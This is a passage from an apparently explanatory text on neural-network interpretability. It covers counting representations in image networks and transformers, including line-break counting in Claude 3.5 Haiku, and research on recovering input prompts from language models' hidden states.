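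Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier. They then presented patterns of 1 to 30 dots to the shuffled network, again in three sets, and still found units tuned to number. Shuffling keeps the trained weight values but destroys their arrangement. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes the same finding in randomly initialised networks, whose weight values don't come from training.

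One explanation is that tuned units combine others that rise or fall with number. A small example shows how little this takes. For a number n of dots,

t = ReLU(3 − ReLU(n − 5) − ReLU(5 − n))

is 3 when n is 5, 2 when n is 4 or 6, 1 when n is 3 or 7, and 0 for every other whole number. The first inner neuron rises with n and the second falls. If total dot area replaces n in the formula, the result is a neuron tuned to a particular area. A peak at a preferred value is therefore no evidence of counting by itself, and everything depends on the controls.

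*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity* says that both the trained-network and the untrained-network study showed that tuned units can arise from summation units. Nasr and colleagues' results don't fit that summary very well. When they silenced the summation units, the share of tuned units and their average tuning stayed much the same. Units whose activity rises or falls too weakly to be classed as summation units might still have contributed, so the experiment doesn't settle where the tuning comes from.

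Others think that summation is the more basic code. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, a review, describes an earlier network by Stoianov and Zorzi that learned to reconstruct 51,200 simple images with up to 32 objects. The activity of some hidden units tracked the number of objects, and the activity of others tracked their size. The number units' activity changed steadily with number instead of peaking at a preferred number. The review argues that a network can be sensitive to number without number detectors.

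The controls for area and density leave other quantities free to vary. If n round dots of equal size share a fixed total area A, their edges have a total length of 2√(πAn). Going from 4 dots to 16 therefore doubles the edge length, and image networks are very good at responding to edges. A pure edge detector would find it harder to pass the test, because a unit must respond alike in all three sets and edge length grows differently in each. But there were only 21 pictures per number across the three sets, and the test could have missed a real difference.

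In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) gave people and deep networks the same comparison task. They arranged the pictures to measure how much non-numerical features contributed, instead of trying to hold those features constant. The networks reproduced the pattern of human performance. The researchers present this as a way to reconcile the view that human number sense rests on a dedicated system for number with the view that people estimate number from quantities such as area and density. Their approach seems better than sorting units into number detectors and everything else, because a unit's response can depend on both number and non-numerical features.

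*Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one and found that groups of units jointly code the number of objects in photographs, and that this coding does depend on training. The paper suggests that learning to separate objects from their background may be responsible. This is plausible, since dots on a plain background are already separated from it.

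These experiments show only that the networks' layers contain enough information to estimate how many dots a simple picture has, and much of that information comes from the architecture. None of them found an exact count or showed that the networks use the count to name objects.

### Characters before a line break

A language model has a reason to count characters when it reads an email archive or a court ruling with lines of fixed width, because it has to predict when each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The likely next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should break the line.

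The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe after an early layer predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. When they averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions, whereas a straight line would need one. The count is therefore not stored along a single direction, although the probe's high R² would normally suggest that it is.

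A probe can still do well because the curve, unlike the circle in the table, doesn't close up. It is like a spiral staircase, where height alone shows how far someone has climbed even though the stairs keep turning. A set of 150 classifiers, one for each count, had a typical error of 5 characters, so the model's count at this stage is an estimate, whereas the MD5 network's length register is exact.

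Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features that respond to different stretches of the line. These features are directions in the activations that a separate model had learned to pick out. One responds at around 35–55 characters and another at around 45–65. As with the dot units, the stretches get longer as the count rises. They treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, with each feature marking a section of the curve.

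One reason for a model to represent counts along a curve instead of a straight line is that the vectors for different counts can then have similar lengths and still point in different directions. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along one direction, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activation vectors to a similar length, which would squeeze the larger counts together.

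The other reason is that the character count has to be compared with the line width. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, takes a dot product between a vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, and draws most on the tokens with the highest products. In Haiku, the token for each earlier line break carries the width of the line it ended. If the count and the width were each a single number, the head could only multiply them. A line with 42 of 50 characters would give 2,100, and one with 40 of 150 would give 6,000, although the first is nearly full and the second is mostly empty.

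With points on a circle, a dot product can pick out a difference. Let the count i have the vector (cos iθ, sin iθ), and let the width w have (cos wθ, sin wθ). If the head first rotates the count's vector by εθ, the dot product becomes

cos((w − i − ε)θ),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. For ε = 8, that happens at 42 characters out of 50 and equally at 92 out of 100. Haiku's curve has more dimensions than a circle, but the researchers found heads whose weights do this, turning the count's curve until it lines up with the width's at a small offset.

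One such head isn't precise enough. The first one examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The summed output of several heads with different offsets spaces the possible remaining lengths more evenly along a curve in two dimensions. Late in the model, the remaining length and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear threshold can compare them. On real text, such a threshold separated places with line breaks from those without at an AUC of 0.91.

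### Changing the count in the middle of a run

In the first of two tests of the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the activations in its subspace to zero at one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size.

Then they changed the count itself. For an activation vector a on a line with 42 characters, they computed

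a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average vector for count c. They did this at three neighbouring layers and for the last two words, setting the earlier word's count six characters lower so that the two agreed. The model's line breaks changed with c, even when the replacement was limited to the six dimensions of the curve.

Dalton's attempt to push a carry along a probe's direction, at one token and one layer, had almost no effect. The Haiku edit differs in three ways that might have mattered. It moves from one point on the curve to another, covers several layers, and keeps neighbouring tokens consistent. We can't tell which of these was essential, but an experimenter with only the linear probe, which had an R² of 0.985, would have had no reason to try any of them.

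Even these researchers made little progress at first, when they probed and swapped activations without a map of the computation. They later realised that they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly.

Haiku is a transformer, and it uses attention to build the count. Each token's vector initially contains information about that token alone, including its length. Attention heads in the first layer then collect the count from the tokens since the last line break. For the first few tokens after the break, each head attends to the break and writes an estimate of about four characters, the average token length, times the number of tokens in that stretch. A head whose stretch is eight tokens would write 32. After that, the head spreads its attention over recent tokens and writes a larger estimate, adjusted up or down if those tokens are longer or shorter than average.

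Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. A feedforward network that receives all its text in fixed inputs doesn't need these heads, because one neuron can sum over all the positions at once. It also doesn't need a curve to compare a count with a width, because it can subtract one from the other.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at a single fixed width. Early in training, removing the count's subspace made no difference to the predictions. The curve emerged fairly suddenly, at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately, and its influence on the predictions grew as it formed. This gives some support to the Haiku result from a model small enough to observe throughout training.

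### A count that can go down

In Haiku's task the count only rises until the line ends. Zhang and Li, who showed that transformers can track a class of permutations without the exact one, also trained transformers on a task with a count that rises and falls. There are four tokens, a, a⁻¹, b and b⁻¹, and the model reports three running totals:

- x goes up by 1 at a and down by 1 at a⁻¹.
- y does the same for b and b⁻¹.
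- z goes up by the current x at every b, and down by the current x at every b⁻¹.

The sequences aab, aba and baa all end with x = 2 and y = 1, but z is 2, 1 and 0 respectively. To get z right, a model must account for the number of a's minus the number of a⁻¹'s before each b. The three models each had four transformer blocks and about 3.6 million parameters. Between positions 17 and 100, they got all three totals right about 98% of the time. Beyond position 100, the longest training length, accuracy fell to 27–37%.

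In one model, linear probes on the first block at position 64 recovered the number of a's and the number of a⁻¹'s exactly, after rounding, for all 499 test sequences with a b at that position. A probe trained on shuffled counts did no better than predicting the average. A single probe also recovered the net count x at nine different positions, with an R² above 0.99 from position 16 onwards. Probes did well on x divided by the number of tokens so far too, so the layer may hold a total, an average, or something from which both are easy to compute.

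The result was less clear for the unsigned count, which is the number of a's plus the number of a⁻¹'s. As a control, Zhang and Li trained probes for unsigned counts on randomly reassigned targets. These reached an R² of up to 0.079, above the limit of 0.02 set in advance, so they did not treat their weak results for counts over short stretches of the sequence as evidence. In the net count experiments, control probes scored higher still, up to 0.128, but this made little difference because the real probes scored above 0.99.

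The model may still have an unsigned count over the whole sequence, despite the failed control. If one weighted sum gives the number of a's and another gives the number of a⁻¹'s, adding the two gives the unsigned count. Based on the errors of the separate probes at position 64, the average error of this sum is at most about 0.17.

They then tried to change the counts. They estimated how the first layer's activations change when the net count increases by one, and added twice that change at position 64. A perfect edit would raise the model's predicted x by 2. In the three models it rose by 0.0011, 0.1792 and 0.0012, so only the second model responded clearly, with 9% of the expected increase. The same edit for the unsigned count changed the predicted x by less than 0.000004.

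The comparison shows that not every count-related push affects x, but it can't show whether the models ignore the unsigned count or use it elsewhere in the computation. Even a perfect edit of the unsigned count shouldn't move x, because adding one a and one a⁻¹ raises that count by 2 and leaves x unchanged.

The effect on z is better evidence for the net count. Raising x should raise z at a b and lower it at a b⁻¹, and pushes along the net-count direction had these opposite effects on average. The amount added to z at a single step was harder to isolate. Transferring only the linear component for that amount from one run to another produced at most 0.02% of the expected change. Transferring everything that later tokens receive from that position in the third attention layer produced 64–91% of it, but those vectors carry much more than the count.

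### Counts and quantities that grow with them

A neuron that sums its inputs can look very much like a counter. If the inputs are the character codes of lowercase letters, which range from 97 to 122 and average 109.5, dividing the sum by 109.5 gives roughly the number of letters. For random strings of up to 55 lowercase letters, with every length equally likely, this estimate has an R² of about 0.9995. After rounding, it is exactly right about 84% of the time.

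The neuron still measures total input strength. Five z's give 610 and six a's give 582, so the shorter string scores higher. A counter has to add the same amount for every item, and no weighted sum of raw character codes can do that. The network first has to turn each character into a 1, as a length counter for MD5 can do with two ReLU neurons per character position.

Random test strings rarely distinguish a counter from a measure of total strength, because longer strings usually have a higher total. Two kinds of chosen strings can distinguish them. A counter should stay the same across strings of equal length with very different letters, and it should change across strings of different lengths with nearly the same total strength. For dots, the equal-area set provides the second test, which has to be repeated for edge length and any other quantity the network might be measuring instead.

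Haiku's count falls between an exact count of characters and an estimate based on something that grows with the count. Counting four characters for every token is such an estimate, and adjusting for longer and shorter tokens brings it closer to an exact count. Gurnee and colleagues still found character sequences that divert some of the attention heads involved and disrupt the model's estimate of its position in the line. An exact counter's result would not depend on which characters the line contained.

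An intervention can apply the same two tests to what the network uses. In the summing example, an experimenter could record the neuron's activation for "zzzzz" and insert it into a run on "aaaaa". Both strings have five letters, so the output should stay the same if later layers treat the neuron as a length. But the swap raises the activation from 485 to 610, which at 109.5 per letter corresponds to about one extra letter.

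## Recovering a prompt from a language model's hidden states

Each layer of the MD5 network produces one vector of activations, while each layer of a transformer language model produces one for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers call these vectors hidden states. Within a single pass, values still move only forward through the layers, so we can again ask whether a layer preserves the input. In the models discussed here, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t.

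A researcher might try to recover a text from all the hidden states of a layer or from only the last token's hidden state. With all of them, the researcher has to recover only one new token from each vector, rather than the whole text from a single vector.

### A theorem about almost all weights

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the last vector is almost always enough in principle. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

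- The vocabulary and the maximum text length are finite, so there are finitely many prompts.
- The starting weights are random and come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training then takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- Every function in the network is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals the sum of a power series. This is true of tanh and of GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU.

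Under these assumptions, the probability that any two prompts share a last-token vector is zero. The proof has four steps.

1. Take two different prompts and let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last vectors when the network has weights θ. D is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper.
2. Find one choice of weights that separates the prompts, which rules out the first possibility. If the prompts end in different tokens, the network can simply pass on the last token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can fetch the differing token.
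3. Random weights with a density land in a set of no volume with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all pairs together.
4. A gradient-descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already proved a similar result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, but only for transformers with random weights, before training.

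### ReLU and whole-number weights

A network with one weight shows why the functions have to be smooth. Suppose the network multiplies an input of 1 or 2 by its weight θ, then applies an activation function. With tanh, the two outputs are tanh(θ) and tanh(2θ), which are equal only when θ = 0. With ReLU, both outputs are 0 whenever θ is zero or negative, and a Gaussian weight is negative half the time. The first step of the proof fails for ReLU because the difference between the outputs is zero over a whole region of weights without being zero everywhere.

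The theorem therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks. ReLU transformers may still give different prompts different hidden states, because each block adds its result to its input, so neurons stuck at zero don't erase the input. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer and treats ReLU as slightly outside its scope. He expects a similar argument to work for ReLU but doesn't develop it. The gap hardly matters for language models, since all 18 that Nikolaou and colleagues looked up use real-analytic activation functions. But the theorem can't be used for the MD5 network or BlueDot's classifier, where injectivity depends on the conditions for ReLU layers described earlier.

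Even with a smooth activation function, the theorem wouldn't rule out collisions in the MD5 network, because someone chose its weights by hand. In the tanh example, the one bad weight is 0, a whole number. Whole numbers have no volume among the real numbers, so "almost all weights" would still be true if every network with integer weights had collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues note that a collision is easy to build by giving two tokens the same embedding. A designer might do this on purpose to make a model ignore capital letters.

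Strictly speaking, the same objection applies to every real network. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the possible settings are finitely many points, which have no volume. The training assumption is idealised too. Von Strauss points out that the guarantee doesn't cover capping large gradients or updating weights in low precision, both of which are common in practice. The theorem gives a good reason to expect collisions to be rare, but whether a particular model has any must be tested by experiment.

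### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion comparisons per layer, and counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found no collisions in models from six families, including GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The table shows the smallest distance between any two vectors in models from the other four families.

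| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere the paper gives Llama's smallest last-layer distance as 1.274 instead of 0.620, so the exact values may be unreliable, but both figures are far above the threshold.

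Most of these comparisons were easy, because two texts drawn at random from the web have little in common. The closest pairs the researchers inspected were nearly identical pieces of code, often with extra line breaks at the end of one. In a more demanding test, they took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. They again found no collisions in either GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model. That fits Gemma, whose vocabulary allows about 34 billion pairs for each prompt, but GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, which would give about 13 billion pairs in total.

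Even 343 billion pairs are a tiny fraction of all possible pairs. But the second test checks where collisions seem most likely, so it is much better evidence than a larger random sample would be.

### Finding the tokens one at a time

The same paper introduces SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the hidden states of one layer. It relies on the fact that later tokens can't affect earlier positions.

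1. Start with an empty text.
2. At position t, choose a candidate token, add it to the tokens already found, and run the model up to the chosen layer.
3. Compare the resulting vector at position t with the recorded one. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, try another candidate.

If the vocabulary is a, b and c and the hidden prompt is "ab", at most three tests identify the first token as "a", because the first recorded vector depends only on that token. Identifying the second token takes at most three more tests, each with "a" placed before the candidate. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, this method takes at most about a million tests, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

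Trying candidates in random order is still slow, so SipIt uses gradients to decide which to try next. It starts from an arbitrary embedding, adjusts that embedding to bring the model's vector closer to the recorded one, then tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the adjusted one. A poor ranking slows the search but can't cause a wrong answer, because every token has to pass the same test.

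The tolerance must be less than half the distance between the closest two candidates. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 1,000 candidate tokens, the closest two were on average 1.85 apart after the first layer and 4.64 apart after the last. Errors of up to about 0.9 in the recorded vectors would be harmless at a typical position in the first layer, although this limit would be smaller with the full vocabulary.

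In the main GPT-2 Small test, SipIt recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds. SipIt was also fully accurate on the two larger models, taking 73 seconds on Mistral-7B and 345 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B. It tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, so most of the difference between these two times comes from Llama's vocabulary being four times as large.

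In another GPT-2 test with 100-token prompts, SipIt took less time to recover random tokens (107 seconds) than natural sentences (129 to 146 seconds). It evidently gets the text from the vectors, because a method that guessed from the patterns of ordinary English would have had more trouble with random tokens.

SipIt needs the model's weights and the vector recorded at every position in a known layer. Someone might get these vectors from a leaked cache or from a service that splits a model between a user's device and a server. The theorem concerns only the vector at the last position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that vector alone to future work.

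SipIt never recovers an early token from a late vector, so its success doesn't confirm the theorem's claim about the last vector. SipIt would recover every prompt even from a transformer without attention, in which each vector depends only on its own token and position, and the last vector therefore contains no information about earlier tokens.

### Choosing a token only at the end

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also work through the positions in order. For each position, they adjust a stand-in embedding step by step until the model's last-layer vector is close to the recorded one. They test real tokens only after this adjustment, trying those nearest the embedding and keeping the first that reproduces the recorded vector. If none does, they keep the nearest.

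They tested GPT-2 Small on ten-token texts, mostly from the web collection C4. The last column counts texts with every token correct.

| Text source | Maximum steps | Tokens considered | Seconds per token | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 11.1 | 10% |
| C4 | 600 | 100 | 9.7 | 35% |
| C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 15.4 | 66.9% |
| C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 27.5 | 97.5% |

More steps seem to account for roughly half of the rise from 66.9% to 97.5%. The paper attributes the rise to considering more tokens, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with 2,000 tokens considered, 2,000 steps gave about 84%.

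SipIt recovered all of the same 100 texts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slowest setting of the newer method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. Even a 97.5% recovery rate would be too low for long texts, because at the same error rate per token, only about 78% of 100-token texts would be fully recovered. The optimisation also gets harder at later positions.

Recovery can fail because many embeddings that belong to no token may give almost the same vector as the right one. The injectivity theorem doesn't rule this out, since it compares only real tokens. If the stand-in settles on one of these embeddings, the nearest real token can be wrong. According to Słowikowski and Majewski, this happens most with common words such as "the", "and" and "of", because their embeddings are crowded together. Of 542 failures, 417 were on tokens that begin with a space, as most English words do in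 GPT-2's vocabulary. Such tokens are also very frequent in the texts, so the failure count alone exaggerates how hard they are to recover. The method rarely failed on names, digits and technical terms, which is a privacy concern because sensitive details usually consist of these.

An attacker using this method could also tell, without seeing the original text, whether the recovery had worked. After choosing each token, the researchers ran the model on it and measured the remaining error. By the end of a text, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger when a token was wrong than when all were right.

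### Reading a single vector

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) attempts the harder task of recovering a text from its last vector alone. It trains a small network, called an adapter, to turn the vector into a few artificial token embeddings. A second language model then writes out the text from these embeddings. The adapter is trained on 640,000 Wikipedia passages, and the method has no final search to check the result.

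On 16-token passages, the method recovers about half of the tokens. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B writing the text, the ROUGE-1 score was 0.64 for vectors from Gemma-7B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama's own vectors, the score falls from about 0.6 with 8 tokens to about 0.3 with 64. The recovered text preserves the topic much better, and topic scores for the longest of these texts are within 20% of those for the shortest.

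The recovered text mostly loses specific details. Rep2Text turned "List of shipwrecks in September 1842" into "List of shipwrecks in January 1840", and a page about people called Rob James into one with the same layout about people called Mark Jones. On imitation medical notes, "80yo M, dementia, agitated overnight" became a 70-year-old man with a history of dementia. The decoder fills gaps with plausible details, so fluent output doesn't show that the text is correct.

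Zhao and colleagues describe the decline with length as an information bottleneck, but a weak decoder would produce the same decline even if the vector still identified the text. The scores clearly depend on the decoder. For the same Mistral vectors, ROUGE-1 was 0.52 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama decoder and 0.47 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen decoder. Training on more passages also raised the scores, although the gains were getting small by 640,000 passages. As with any probe, the score is a lower bound on what the vector retains.

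### Rounding and the size of a vector

A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which can hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The model has about 128,000 possible tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, and 16 tokens carry at most 272. Lack of space therefore can't explain why Rep2Text recovers only half of a 16-token text.

The last vector's 65,536 bits are enough to give every text of up to about 3,860 tokens a different vector, but Llama-3.1-8B accepts texts of about 128,000 tokens. There are far more texts of that length than possible vectors, so some must share a last vector. Using 32 bits per number would only double the limit. The theorem avoids this problem by treating activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Nearly all the colliding texts would be gibberish, as with the many texts that share an MD5 digest. Nobody knows how to find two texts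 that share a last vector.

Collisions can appear much earlier if a system rounds the activations heavily. For example, rounding to the nearest 0.25 turns both 0.55 and 0.60 into 0.5. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. He also divided the distance between two vectors by the number of tokens in which their prompts differed. For the pairs that were hardest to tell apart, this distance per token shrank as the texts grew longer, so long texts leave less margin for rounding.

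Rounding the weights has a different effect, because the activations can still take finely spaced values. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. They say that this rounding more than doubles the smallest distance between vectors, but their 4-bit figures show smaller increases for Llama (1.27 to 2.28) and Mistral (1.14 to 1.75). The distances may have grown only because all the vectors became longer.

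SipIt recovered all 50 test prompts from versions of Mistral and Llama with 4-bit weights. This is evidence of noise tolerance only if SipIt used the original weights to calculate the hidden state for each candidate token. If it used the 4-bit weights for these as well as for the hidden states it was inverting, the right token would match exactly, with no noise to tolerate.

### Identifying a text without storing it

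Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that companies should protect them like the user's own words. This is reasonable for privacy, because someone with the hidden states and the model's weights can recover the prompt, whatever form it takes inside the model.

Recovering the text this way doesn't show that the vectors contain a copy of it. Suppose someone published the MD5 digest of "b", then of "bi", then of "bit", and so on up to "bitter lesson". Anyone could recover the phrase by testing the 95 printable ASCII characters at each position, which takes at most 13 × 95 = 1,235 tests, even though no digest stores any part of the phrase. The recovery works because anyone can run MD5 on each guess, just as SipIt runs the language model.

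SipIt and the optimisation method therefore show that the vectors determine the text, which is the weakest of the four claims about what a layer holds. Rep2Text reads the vector without running the original model, but its reader, a trained adapter attached to a model with billions of parameters, is far from simple.

When a model gives every text its own vector, showing that the vector determines some property of the text reveals little about the model, as Pimentel and colleagues accepted for probes. For example, if the last vector identifies the prompt, it also determines the prompt's MD5 digest, but that doesn't mean Llama computes MD5.

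The theorem also changes how we should interpret some failed probes. In Zhang and Li's permutation task, neither the probes nor the network's own outputs could distinguish the four products in a class. If those transformers satisfy the theorem's assumptions, their last vectors still determined the exact product in unrounded arithmetic, but only in a form the networks could not use.

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested whether prompts that lead to the same next word still produce different vectors. They took 10,000 different 50-token passages and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The model's next word was always "dog", but the last vectors all differed. In Mistral's last layer, the closest two were 3.49 apart. The vectors therefore carried information about the opening passage that did not affect the model's choice of word.

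### Asking a model to describe the vectors

Some researchers have a language model describe hidden states in words or answer questions about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the answers from two such methods reveal anything beyond the input text. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state into another run of a model, alongside a question. LIT trains a model to answer questions about all the hidden states of a layer.

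The first experiment used questions about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. In the baseline, the answering model received the original text and the question, but no hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline and LIT were both right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline was right 68% of the time, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

They then trained a model to reconstruct the text from layer 15 of Llama and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. Its answers were also right 64% of the time, averaged over the six kinds of fact. LIT's answers could therefore come entirely from recovering the text and looking up the fact in the answering model's own memory. The benchmark can't rule this out, though the experiment doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

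To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the target model on their biographies. The target model learned the facts, but neither method recovered any of them from its hidden states. When the roles were reversed, so that only the answering model had learned the facts, LIT named the correct attributes 12–45% of the time and Patchscopes 24–50%.

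Some of those answers were probably right by luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes is scored as correct if any one of its many outputs is right. But the target model did not even contain the list of invented values, so the answers must have come from the answering model. A nonlinear probe also produces the answer itself when it computes parity from three copied bits, but the answering model retrieved its answers from memory.
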